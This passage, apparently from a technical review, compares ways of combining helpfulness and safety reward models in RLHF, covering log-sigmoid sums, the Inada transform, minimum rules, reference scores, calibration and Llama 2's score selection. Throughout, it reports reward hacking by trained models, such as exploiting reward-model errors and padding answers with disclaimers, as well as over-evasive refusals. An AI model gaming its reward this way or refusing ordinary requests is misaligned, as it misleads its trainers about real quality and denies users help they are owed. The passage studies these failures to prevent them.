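| 4 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 6.6 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 54.6 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.14 |
| −3 | −7 | 0.953 | 0.999 | 1.05 |
| −5 | −5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 1.00 |

At d_h = 2 and d_s = −2, the rate is e², or about 7.4. To get the same rate from a weighted sum, a developer would have to set w to about 0.12. The weighted sum would then apply that rate to over-cautious responses too, for which the log-sigmoid sum has a rate of only 0.14.

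Multiplying out the two sigmoids explains the pattern:

R = −log(1 + e^(−d_h) + e^(−d_s) + e^(−d_h − d_s)).

- **Both scores well above their references.** The 1 dominates, so R is close to its maximum of zero. What slope remains mostly belongs to the lower score, and the exchange rate is roughly e^(d_h − d_s). Further improvement earns little, so unless γ is very small, the base model largely decides which of these responses is likelier.
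- **One score above and the other below.** The exponential of the low score dominates. Training gives nearly full credit for raising that score and almost none for raising the other.
- **Both scores well below.** The last term dominates, which makes R nearly equal to d_h + d_s. The exchange rate is close to 1, as in the raw sum.

### How much helpfulness can make up for

Since log σ(d_h) is always negative, R can never exceed log σ(d_s), whereas the raw sum has no such cap. At d_s = −2, where the response beats its safety reference 12% of the time, the cap on R is −2.13. A response that ties with both references scores −1.39, so it outranks every response with d_s = −2, no matter how helpful. More generally, it outranks every response whose chance of beating the safety reference is below 25%.

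The largest possible gain in helpfulness raises p_h to 1, which multiplies p_h · p_s by 1/p_h. Even a perfectly helpful alternative needs p_s of at least 0.81 to match the balanced response, so the developer gives up at most nine percentage points of safety. This cap also limits reward hacking, because pushing the helpfulness model's score far beyond its reliable range adds almost nothing to the combined score.

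The cap limits the reward but does not rule out unsafe responses. At γ = 1, a response with p_s = 0.12 keeps at most 12% of its original weight, and at γ = 0.1 it keeps less than a billionth. However, training rescales the weights so that the probabilities sum to one. If all the other responses to the prompt lose as much weight or more, the unsafe response can stay common or become more common.

### When trading comes back

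The protection is weak when both scores are far below their references, because a response can then trade safety for helpfulness almost one for one. A response with d_h = −3 and d_s = −7 has the same raw sum, −10, as one with −5 on both. The log-sigmoid sum favours the second response by a factor of only about 1.04 at γ = 1 and 1.4 at γ = 0.1, even though that response is about seven times more likely to beat the safety reference.

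Setting very demanding references in order to be strict can therefore backfire. If the model rarely comes near them, the log-sigmoid sum behaves like the raw sum for most responses. Wang and colleagues make a related point about single rewards, where setting the reference far too high only shifts the scores by a constant and has no effect on training.

A similar problem arises with dangerous requests, for which the base model may have no response that the reward models score as both helpful and safe. Suppose a refusal has p_h = 0.01 and p_s = 0.99, while detailed compliance has p_h = 0.99 and p_s = 0.05. The products are 0.0099 and 0.0495, so training at γ = 1 favours compliance by a factor of 5, close to the factor of 5.2 under the raw sum. Low safety still caps the compliant response's score, but low helpfulness caps the refusal's score even lower, because the conjunction treats both properties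 alike.

One remedy is to give safety more weight. Wang and colleagues add the two terms without weights, writing that weighting "doesn't have a clear motivation or interpretation", and adjust the references instead. But a whole-number weight can be interpreted as a number of judges. Doubling log σ(d_s) makes the total the logarithm of p_h · p_s², the probability that a helpfulness judge and two independent safety judges all approve. In the example, the refusal then beats compliance by a factor of about 4. When both scores are far below their references, a one-unit change in safety affects the total about as much as a two-unit change in helpfulness. The cap on an unsafe response's total is also twice as far below zero.

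Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, also penalise low safety scores more steeply. They borrow from the Inada conditions in economics, under which an extra unit of a good is worth a great deal to someone with almost none of it and almost nothing to someone with plenty. The log-sigmoid transform flattens out for high scores, but for low ones its slope never exceeds 1. With the settings Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose, the transformed safety score is

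2 · (r_s − τ) for r_s at or below the threshold τ, and log(r_s − τ + 1) above it.

They added this safety term to the raw helpfulness score. Below the threshold, one unit of safety therefore changes the combined score as much as two units of helpfulness, even when both scores are very low.

But the helpfulness score stays linear and uncapped, so a sufficiently helpful response can still make up for any lack of safety. They also used a fixed threshold of zero on the raw score, which brings back the problem of the unidentified constant C(x). In their tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, another language model judged the trained model's responses less harmful than those of a raw-sum baseline in 75% of non-tied comparisons. Helpfulness was about even. They did not compare their transform with the log-sigmoid one.

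### Are the two judgements independent?

The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single fixed response. Different people judge the same text differently, and the assumption fails if knowing someone's verdict on its helpfulness would change the prediction of the verdict on its safety. Helpfulness and safety can still be strongly opposed across responses, as on requests for help with a crime, without violating the assumption.

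Even without independence, the joint probability has limits. A response can't be good on both properties more often than on either one. And since it fails on helpfulness with probability 1 − p_h and on safety with probability 1 − p_s, it fails on at least one with probability no higher than the sum of these. Therefore

max(0, p_h + p_s − 1) ≤ P(both good) ≤ min(p_h, p_s).

However the two properties depend on each other, the probability of being good on both is between 0.80 and 0.90 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the unsafe one. The balanced response is therefore between 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to be good on both, so the main example doesn't require independence.

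For weaker responses, the limits are much further apart. If p_h and p_s are both 0.5, the joint probability could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, while the product is 0.25. If both scores are −5, the joint probability could be as high as 0.0067, about 150 times the product. With the strongest positive dependence, a response with these scores would be about 7 times as likely to be good on both properties as one scoring −3 and −7, although their log-sigmoid sums are almost equal. The independence assumption therefore matters most when both scores are low, which is also where the rule gives the least protection.

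Several things could make the judgements dependent:

- **An ambiguous request.** Someone asks how to open a locked front door. An annotator who pictures a locked-out owner may find clear instructions both helpful and safe, while one who pictures a burglar may object to them on both counts. This dependence is positive, and the product underestimates the joint probability.
- **A general impression.** If the same person makes both judgements, liking or disliking a response overall can carry over from one to the other. Separate annotators and guidelines, such as Llama 2's, should reduce this effect.
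- **Expertise.** A chemist who recognises that a recipe for a toxic compound works will judge it helpful and unsafe. A layperson who takes it for nonsense may judge it unhelpful and harmless. This dependence is negative, and the product overestimates the joint probability.

Labels for different attributes may also contain correlated errors. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) models each labelled score as a true value plus random noise, and allows the noise in the overall preference to be positively correlated with the noise in each specific attribute. The paper assumes this for a proof and does not measure it, but the assumption is plausible when annotators rate several attributes of the same text.

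Whether adding the scores works well also depends on how developers train the reward models. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) examines a similar case, in which a model scores each step of a solution and the developer combines the scores. Multiplying them is reasonable if each score is the probability that its own step is correct, but not if each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, because these estimates overlap. In that case, the paper reports that using only the last score works clearly better than using the product or the minimum. A helpfulness model trained partly on safety pairs, as Llama 2's was, may overlap similarly with the safety model. Its score already falls somewhat for unsafe responses, so adding the safety term would penalise the same fault twice.

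A developer can check the assumption by asking several people to judge the same responses against both references. If it holds, the share of people who approve of a response on both counts should be close to the product of the two separate shares. Averaging over many responses first would mix the dependence between the two judgments of a single response with the ordinary conflict between helpfulness and safety.

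### Taking the minimum instead

Another way to require both properties is to score a response by its weaker one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry gives three basic forms of "and" for degrees of truth x and y between 0 and 1: the minimum min(x, y); the product x · y, which corresponds to adding log-sigmoid scores; and max(x + y − 1, 0). If x and y are probabilities, the minimum is the highest possible probability that both hold, and the last form is the lowest. Using the minimum of p_h and p_s therefore amounts to assuming the strongest possible positive dependence between the judgements.

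The minimum is 0.90 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other two. With the logarithm of the minimum as the reward and γ = 1, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 2, close to the product's 1.8. Taking the minimum of the centred scores without the log-sigmoid transform raises the factor to 11. Best-of-k selects the same response either way, because the transform doesn't change the order of the responses.

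When both scores are very low, the minimum prevents the trade that the log-sigmoid sum allows, since −5 is clearly higher than −7. But the minimum doesn't depend on the higher score, so if a response has p_h = 0.5, its p_s can fall from 0.99 to 0.5 without lowering the reward, while the product falls by about half. The minimum also doesn't solve the problem of dangerous requests, because it scores the harmful compliance (0.05) above the refusal (0.01).

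van Krieken and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compared these forms as training signals for neural networks. The minimum passes a gradient only to its lowest input. The product passes one to every input, but the gradient for one input shrinks when another input is low. Taking the logarithm of the product removes this interaction, because the derivative with respect to x is then 1/x whatever the other inputs are. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) still draws much the same distinctions.

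These results concern networks trained by passing gradients back through a logical formula. PPO and GRPO treat the reward as a plain number and pass no gradient through it, but the slopes still show how much a slightly better response would raise the reward. With the log-sigmoid sum, an improvement in safety raises the reward by the same amount whether the response is helpful or useless, while with the untransformed product it would add almost nothing when the response is useless.

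Results on math problems suggest that the choice between the minimum and the product may matter little for best-of-k. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two as ways to combine the scores of a solution's steps, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The product gave correct answers to 78.2% of the problems and the minimum to 77.6%. When the researchers counted neutral steps as bad, the product fell to 77.4% and the minimum rose to 77.8%. The differences are only two or three problems. But the steps of a solution rarely conflict as helpfulness and safety do, so the difference could be larger for chat models.

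There is also a compromise between the minimum and the product. Dropping the last term from the expanded formula gives

R = −log(1 + e^(−d_h) + e^(−d_s)),

which corresponds to a form of "and" known in fuzzy logic as the Hamacher product. Its exchange rate is e^(d_h − d_s) everywhere, so the weaker score always counts for more, even when both are very low. At γ = 1, it favours the response with −5 on both scores over the one with −3 and −7 by a factor of 3.8. Wang and colleagues did not test this rule, so a developer would have to check how well it works in training.

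### Computing the reward

Logarithms also help with numerical accuracy. Multiplying many small numbers can produce a result too small for a computer to represent, and *logLTN* (2023), a paper on fuzzy logic in log space, suggests summing their logarithms instead. With only two scores, the greater risk is in computing the sigmoid first and then taking its logarithm. The largest number in the common 16-bit floating-point format is about 65,500, which is less than e^12. If a response scores 12 below its reference, calculating 1/(1 + e^12) directly gives zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which can ruin a training update even if it occurs only once.

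The following version avoids this because it never takes the exponential of a positive number. As a check, two centred scores of 0 should give −1.386, and scores of 2 and −2 should give −2.254.

```
function log_sigmoid(d):
    return min(d, 0) − log1p(exp(−abs(d)))   # log1p(z) = log(1 + z)

function combined_reward(x, y):
    d_h = r_h(x, y) − ref_h(x)   # helpfulness relative to its reference
    d_s = r_s(x, y) − ref_s(x)   # safety relative to its reference
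    return log_sigmoid(d_h) + log_sigmoid(d_s)

for each prompt x:
    sample responses y from the current model
    score each y with combined_reward(x, y)
    update the model on these rewards, with KL penalty γ
```

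## Choosing the reference scores, and what the experiments found

The log-sigmoid sum needs a reference score for each property on every prompt. It also needs reward models whose score differences are accurate log-odds, because otherwise the sigmoid of a centred score can't be interpreted as a probability. The reference scores and the accuracy of the log-odds both affect which responses training favours.

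### Where the references come from

Wang and colleagues recommend a reference score that represents a good response, that the language model can achieve, and that lies in the range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. They obtained this score differently for helpfulness and safety.

For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference responses. The probability p_s is the chance that people would judge the response less harmful than a refusal. A plain refusal gets about 50%. An ordinary answer to an innocent question presumably gets about the same, since neither does any harm, while instructions for a crime get far less.

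A refusal is too low a bar for helpfulness, because almost any attempt at an answer beats it. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how well the base model already does. They drew 64 responses to each prompt, scored them with the helpfulness model, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then trained two models to predict these numbers for any prompt. Assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, the reference is

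ref_h(x) = mean(x) + z · sd(x),

where z is 0 for the median, about 0.7 for the 75th percentile and about 1.04 for the 85th. Suppose the scores for a prompt have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A response that scores 3.0 has an 86% chance of beating the median reference, 69% for the 75th percentile and 56% for the 85th.

The normal distribution fits poorly when the responses fall into two groups. Suppose the base model complies with a dangerous request 60% of the time, with a safety score of −4, and refuses the rest of the time, with a score of 4. Most responses comply, so the true median is −4, but the normal approximation puts it at −0.8.

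This example also shows a risk in taking the safety reference from the base model's own responses. Compliance with the dangerous request gets a p_s of 50% when the reference is the true median, because the two scores are equal, but only 0.03% when the reference is a refusal, which scores 8 higher. A developer whose training prompts include dangerous requests therefore has good reason to use a refusal as the safety reference, even if the helpfulness reference is a percentile.

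The procedure for helpfulness can probably use fewer reference responses. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained on the plain sigmoid of the centred score and varied the number of reference responses per prompt from one to ten. The training curves were similar, so a single response from the base model was enough. However, a randomly chosen response is a less demanding reference than the 85th percentile, and their tests used one reward model and no logarithm.

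### References in place of a weight

The reference determines where the log-sigmoid score flattens. The following table shows how much the transformed score gains when the raw score rises from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, for three references.

| Reference | Gain from 0 to 2 | Gain from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (too low) | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 9 (too high) | 2.00 | 1.99 |

If the reference is too low, mediocre responses get close to the maximum reward, so improving them adds little reward. If the reference is too high, both gains are almost 2, as they would be with raw scores.

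With two properties, the references also determine which one training concentrates on. If a response is 2 above its reference on both helpfulness and safety, one unit of safety is worth one unit of helpfulness. If the helpfulness reference is then raised by 1, the response is only 1 above it, and a unit of safety is worth 0.44 units of helpfulness. Raising a property's reference therefore works like giving that property more weight, except when the response is far below both references.

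Wang and colleagues chose the references for their joint experiments using results from their baseline, a weighted sum of the raw scores. With best-of-k, the best weight was w = 0.5, so they treated helpfulness and safety alike and used the base model's median for both. With reinforcement learning, the best weight was 0.6 in favour of helpfulness, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, compared with the 85th they had used for helpfulness alone. They argue that a lower reference is enough in joint training because the conflict between the two goals keeps the scores from levelling off too early.

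The paper acknowledges that its choices of reference scores are probably not optimal. The scores still need tuning, but they are easier to interpret than a weight, because a developer can read responses that score at the 75th percentile and decide whether they are good enough.

### The scale of the scores

Subtracting a reference score removes the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined, but it doesn't correct an error in scale. In principle, the loss determines the scale. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the two responses' scores differ by 1. A model that scores them 2 apart is overconfident, because it predicts 88%.

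Suppose a developer has to choose between response A, with d_h = 2 and d_s = −1, and response B, with d_h = −1 and d_s = 1. The table shows the effect of replacing the safety model with one that ranks responses identically but doubles every score.

| | A: chance of beating both references | B: chance of beating both references | Favoured at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety scores | 24% | 20% | A, by a factor of 6 |
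| Doubled safety scores | 10% | 24% | B, by a factor of about 3,400 |

In a weighted sum, doubling the safety scores has the same effect as doubling their weight. In the log-sigmoid sum, doubling them makes safety count for more when d_s was originally below about 0.9 and for less when it was above. An overconfident safety model therefore penalizes unsafe responses more, but it also stops rewarding improvements sooner.

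A margin in the reward model's loss, such as Llama 2's, creates this kind of overconfidence on purpose. Suppose people prefer one response to another with probability q, and the loss subtracts the same margin m whichever response they choose. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero shows that the fitted score difference Δ satisfies

q · σ(m − Δ) = (1 − q) · σ(m + Δ).

With m = 0, the solution is the logit of q, as it should be. A positive margin makes the difference larger, so its sigmoid overstates how strongly people prefer the better response.

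| Actual preference | Sigmoid of the score difference, margin 1 | Sigmoid of the score difference, margin 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 91% |
| 75% | 86% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.4% |

Llama 2's margin varied with the annotator's rating, so its scores would not match this table exactly, but they are distorted in the same direction. A model trained with a margin may rank responses better, but its centred scores are no longer log-odds, so adding their log-sigmoids no longer gives the log-probability that a response is good on both properties.

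A developer can partly correct this distortion by dividing all the scores, including the references, by the number T that minimises the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, without a margin, on held-out pairs. No single T corrects it completely, because the right divisor depends on how strong the preference is. With a margin of 1, it is 1.8 for pairs with a 60% preference and 1.4 for pairs with a 90% preference.

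Calibration can also fail at the top of the range when the loss has no margin. Fu and colleagues compared their reward model's predicted chance of beating the base model's response with the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The two agreed well up to about 80%, but predictions above that were a poor guide to actual quality. The log-sigmoid transform limits the effect of this error, since a rise from 80% to 100% adds only 0.22 to the reward.

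The scale problem also affects systems in which a language model grades responses against a list of criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines the gap between the scores the model gives to responses that satisfy a criterion and those that don't. If the gap is 0.8 for one criterion and 0.2 for another, the first has four times the influence at equal weights. The paper corrects this by transforming the scores so that every criterion has the same gap.

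Another option is to discard the scale. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces a score with its quantile among the base model's responses to the same prompt. For continuous scores, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and doubling every score leaves them unchanged. But a quantile doesn't measure absolute quality, so if all the base model's responses to a prompt are dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets a quantile close to 1.

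### Training for one property at a time

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on Anthropic's comparison data, with 44,000 pairs for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train the reward models and the other half to train the language model. Each reward model was a T5-base with 220 million parameters. The language model was PaLM-2-XXS, a small model from Google. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in the helpfulness data, then trained it with PPO for 20,000 steps at several values of γ.

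When they trained for one property at a time, they judged the results in two ways. First, they scored the responses with a larger reward model, T5-XXL. A response won if its score beat the 85th percentile of the base model's responses on helpfulness or the 95th percentile on harmlessness. Second, they used a larger PaLM 2 model to pick the better of two responses, sampling eight answers for each order of the pair and taking the majority verdict. Under both methods, training on the log-sigmoid scores produced higher win rates than training on raw scores at every distance from the base model.

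Comparing at equal distance matters because the transform changes how far a given γ lets the model move. Once a response scores well above its reference, moving further adds almost no reward but still increases the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues therefore needed a smaller γ with the transform to reach the same divergence. In the joint experiments, they used values from about 0.014 to 0.11 for the log-sigmoid sum, compared with 0.085 to 0.20 for the raw sum at equal weights. A developer who switches from raw to transformed scores but keeps the old γ would get a model that has learned less, and might wrongly blame the transform.

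At roughly equal divergence, the models trained on transformed scores produced fewer responses with very low reward scores and fewer with very high ones. The transform also reduced two habits that reward models tend to score too highly. The model trained on raw helpfulness scores often formatted its answers as lists, and the one trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

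An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two parts of the transform separately. Subtracting the reference without taking the log-sigmoid made no difference to performance, as the theory predicts. Taking the log-sigmoid of the raw score, which amounts to using a reference of zero on every prompt, gave worse results than the raw score itself. Fu and colleagues later found a similar result for the plain sigmoid, which worked far better on centred scores than on uncentred ones.

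### Training for both properties together

For the joint experiments, Wang and colleagues used the same reward models and language model. They used only prompts from the helpfulness data for reinforcement learning, because Anthropic's earlier work had shown that too many harmlessness prompts make a model evasive. The baseline was the weighted sum of raw scores. They tried every w from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and reported the weights that performed best in the evaluation, which gives the baseline an advantage.

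A response won if the T5-XXL model scored it above the base model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model would win 25% of the time if the two scores were independent, but they conflict, so the actual figure should be lower.

The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the weighted sum, both with best-of-k for k up to 191 and with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues plot these results as curves and call the improvement significant, but they don't state win rates in the text. The curves are better evidence of which method wins more often than of the exact size of the gain.

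The transform could have helped by favouring responses that are good on both properties, or by reducing reward hacking by capping the reward for very high scores. The best-of-k results help separate these effects because every response still comes from the base model and the output distribution stays fairly close to the base model's. The KL divergence is at most log k − (k − 1)/k, or about 4.3 at k = 191. If 15% of the base model's responses beat both medians, a draw of 191 contains about 29 of them, and the combining rule strongly affects whether one of them is chosen.

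The log-sigmoid sum did better in this setting and in reinforcement learning runs that stayed close to the base model. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain there mainly to the logical "and". The gap was much larger in runs that moved far from the base model, where reward hacking sets in.

The distribution of the scores supports their explanation. At k = 191 and in reinforcement learning runs with a divergence of about 14, the log-sigmoid sum often produced responses with similar helpfulness and safety scores, while the weighted sum more often produced responses with one high score and one low score.

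The separation isn't perfect, though, because when best-of-k picks the highest raw sum out of 191, it tends to pick responses whose scores are too high by mistake, and the log-sigmoid transform reduces that problem too. Wang and colleagues did not compare the transform with capped raw scores, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the cap alone. They also did not test the minimum of the two scores.

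In the best-of-k experiment, the reference scores were the base model's medians, and a win meant beating those same medians, so the log-sigmoid sum estimates almost exactly what the evaluation measures. The result shows that a developer who wants responses to pass two thresholds should optimise for passing both, but it can't establish whether this is the right goal or how the two methods compare on rare but severe harms.

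In the high-divergence runs, the weighted sum led to more reward hacking than training on a single raw score. Wang and colleagues explain that the weighted sum rewarded extremely high harmlessness scores, even when harmlessness had the smaller weight. To also keep its helpfulness scores up, the language model exploited the helpfulness reward model's errors more heavily. The researchers detected the reward hacking because the T5-XXL scores rose less than those of the small reward models.

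That check is limited too, because T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the small reward models. It can reveal errors peculiar to a small network, but not errors in the data. If annotators tended to prefer confident answers even when they were wrong, T5-XXL and the small models would probably score those answers higher. PaLM 2 also judged the responses on single properties, but the joint win rates come from T5-XXL alone, and no people evaluated the responses. The experiments used only one small language model and one dataset. Since the reinforcement learning prompts came from the helpfulness data, the results provide little evidence about requests that a model ought to refuse.

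### The Inada transform

The transform that Maura-Rivero and colleagues based on the Inada conditions has, in its general form, a threshold τ, a penalty slope β and a curvature c:

T(r) = β · (r − τ) for r ≤ τ,

T(r) = ((r − τ + 1)^(1 − c) − 1) / (1 − c) for r > τ.

The second line becomes log(r − τ + 1) when c = 1 and r − τ, with no flattening, when c = 0. With the chosen values β = 2, c = 1 and τ = 0, a safety score of −3 becomes −6, a score of 3 becomes 1.39 and a score of 9 becomes 2.30. This curve keeps rising slowly without limit, whereas a log-sigmoid score can rise at most 0.69 above its value at the reference.

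They used Gemma 2B, another small Google model, as the language model and as the starting point for the two reward models. Like Wang and colleagues, they trained the reward models on half of Anthropic's data and used the other half of the helpfulness prompts for reinforcement learning. Their baseline was a model trained on the plain sum r_h + r_s, and they did not try other weights. They used a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, to judge pairs of responses.

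The 75% win rate on harmlessness excludes ties, which made up 55% of the comparisons. With ties included, the model trained with the transform won about 34% of comparisons and lost about 11%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues then removed each part of the transform in turn.

| Safety transform | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (β = 2, c = 1) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
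| Without the steeper penalty (β = 1, c = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Without the flattening (β = 2, c = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Removing the flattening made the model somewhat less harmless and more helpful. Removing the steeper penalty had a much larger effect. The model became extremely evasive and lost 93% of the decided comparisons on helpfulness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the evasiveness by reading the responses, but the shape of the curve doesn't explain it, since one would expect a weaker penalty for harm to make a model less cautious.

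Their search over 24 settings found other irregularities. Without the flattening, raising β from 2 to 3 reduced the share of harmlessness wins from 65% to 25%, even though a higher β makes the penalty for unsafe responses steeper. They acknowledge that the method is somewhat sensitive to its settings.

Some settings also give a rough idea of how much results vary for reasons unrelated to the transform. With β = 1 and c = 0, the formula reduces to r − τ, so the reward differs from the baseline's only by a constant, which has no effect in the ideal case. But these runs differed noticeably from the baseline on the validation prompts.

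| Safety transform | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|
| r_s + 10 | 68% | 50% |
| r_s + 1 | 48% | 65% |
| r_s − 5 | 68% | 52% |
| Chosen Inada transform | 77% | 51% |

Two of the three versions of the baseline shifted by a constant beat the original on harmlessness 68% of the time with no loss of helpfulness. This may be due to random variation between runs, or to the constant's effect on early training, before the algorithm has learned what reward to expect. Either way, 75% may greatly overstate the Inada transform's advantage over an ordinary raw sum. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also picked the setting with the best average win rate on these prompts, which tends to select a lucky run. Testing the same trained model on new prompts doesn't correct for that.

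The baseline seems to have been weak. Asked for hot dog toppings, it replied with good wishes, a smiley face, and a statement that it was not a doctor and could not diagnose medical conditions. The disclaimers presumably raised its harmlessness score and the pleasantries its helpfulness score. Beating this model shows that the transform reduced reward hacking, but is weaker evidence that it balances helpfulness and safety well. No best-of-k experiment separates these two effects.

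The two papers also disagree about thresholds. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a single threshold chosen by experiment more scalable than a separate reference for each prompt. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, a reference of zero gave worse results than the raw score, which is evidence against using a single threshold for helpfulness. The Inada experiments don't resolve the disagreement, because they include no version with references that vary by prompt.

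### Later tests

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Wang and colleagues' joint experiment or a direct comparison between the log-sigmoid sum and the Inada transform. The closest independent test is by Fu and colleagues, who included the log-sigmoid transform in a comparison of ways to limit reward hacking with a single reward model. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and set the reference at the 85th percentile. Win rates in the table are against the base model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for response length. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

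| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Raw score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid transform prevented the collapse that the raw score caused, but the trained model was no better than the base model on one benchmark and only slightly better on the other. During training, the model's reward kept rising while its win rate fell. The plain sigmoid, the method Fu and colleagues propose, did best.

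One possible reason is that the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. A very poor response can receive a large negative reward, and Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make it harder for PPO to learn to predict rewards. The test was also harsher than the original experiments. Fu and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.005, about a quarter of the smallest value that Wang and colleagues used with transformed helpfulness scores, and did not compare the methods at equal divergence.

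Replacing the log-sigmoid with the plain sigmoid causes two problems when the reward combines helpfulness and safety. First, the sum p_h + p_s again lets helpfulness make up for poor safety, so a response with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.5 gets the same total as one with 0.75 on both. Second, the sigmoid is almost flat for very unsafe responses, so raising d_s from −6 to −4 adds only 0.016 to the reward, compared with nearly 2 for the log-sigmoid.

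Fu and colleagues also found that the benefit of their transform depends on the model and the training algorithm. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it prevented a collapse under PPO for two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, but made little difference for the newer Qwen3-4B. With GRPO, the Qwen model ended with a win rate of about 84% on raw scores and 81% with the transform. A transform may therefore help less in more recent training than it did in the 2024 experiments with small models and PPO.

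Newer evidence for the logical "and" comes from training that uses checklists instead of reward models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions and found that the appropriateness of its answers collapsed while its checklist scores rose. Grouping the criteria so that a response had to meet several at once, without changing their wording, recovered most of the improvement that the paper's rewritten checklist brought. Adding a KL penalty or changing the weights did not prevent the collapse. Even with the rewritten checklist, appropriateness fell from 54.1 before training to 36.8.

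Other recent work has kept the weighted sum. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) adds four rewards, including one for helpfulness that takes risk into account, and sets the weights to comparable scales so that no reward dominates. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) returns to Anthropic's data with 4-billion-parameter reward models and varies the weight between helpfulness and harmlessness. It uses larger reward models for evaluation, much as Wang and colleagues did. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) transforms its scores, but it applies the sigmoid directly to the reward model's output, the uncentred form that did badly in Fu and colleagues' comparison.

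The broadest recent comparison leaves the log-sigmoid sum out. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine ways of combining objectives, with accuracy, conciseness and clarity as the goals on math problems. They also derived a condition for when a small training step improves an objective: its reward must have a positive covariance with the combined reward, across the model's current responses to a prompt. For a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, the covariance for safety is

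w · Cov(r_s, r_h) + (1 − w) · Var(r_s).

Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 3, safety scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.5. Even with equal weights (w = 0.5), training lowers the average safety score, because the covariance between the safety score and the combined reward is 0.5 · (−1.5) + 0.5 · 1 = −0.25.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell under eight of the nine methods while conciseness and clarity improved, and the ninth failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B and the same procedure, only the plain weighted sum had this problem, and seven of the other methods improved all three objectives. If the base model can matter this much, a result for the log-sigmoid sum on PaLM-2-XXS may not carry over to other models.

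## How Llama 2 selects one score, inverts the sigmoid and whitens

Llama 2's reward uses only one of the two scores for each response. It uses the safety score if the prompt is risky or the response is clearly unsafe, and the helpfulness score otherwise (Touvron et al., 2023).

The paper gives both scores as numbers between 0 and 1. These are σ(r_h) and σ(r_s), the sigmoids of the raw scores, with no reference score subtracted. Four steps turn them into a reward:

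1. Take σ(r_s) if the prompt carries a tag marking it as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if σ(r_s) is below 0.15. Otherwise take σ(r_h).
2. Apply the logit, which turns the selected score back into a raw score.
3. Whiten the result, which rescales the scores to a standard spread.
4. Subtract the KL penalty.

A developer can skip the sigmoid and compare the raw safety score with −1.73, the logit of 0.15.

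```
function selected_score(x, y):
    if tagged(x) or r_s(x, y) < −1.73:
        return r_s(x, y)
    return r_h(x, y)

for each batch of 512 prompts:
    sample one response per prompt from the current model
    scores = whiten(selected_score of every response)
    update the model on these scores, with KL penalty γ
```

This version also avoids a rounding problem. In the common 16-bit format, the sigmoid of any raw score above about 8.3 rounds to exactly 1, whose logit is infinite.

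The KL weight γ was 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. Training ran for 200 to 400 iterations, each with a batch of 512. The formula appears only in the paper's account of PPO, which Meta added after the fourth version of the model. Before that, Meta relied on rejection sampling, but it doesn't explain how it combined the two scores. If Meta used the same selection rule, the logit and the whitening made no difference, because neither changes the order of the responses.

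### What the threshold catches

At a threshold of 0.15, the safety model has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set, so 89% of the responses below the threshold are unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe responses pass.

About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety data are unsafe. If the test set has the same mix, 1,000 responses would include 440 unsafe ones. The threshold would flag 242 of these, along with about 30 safe responses. The remaining 198 unsafe responses would make up 27% of the responses that pass.

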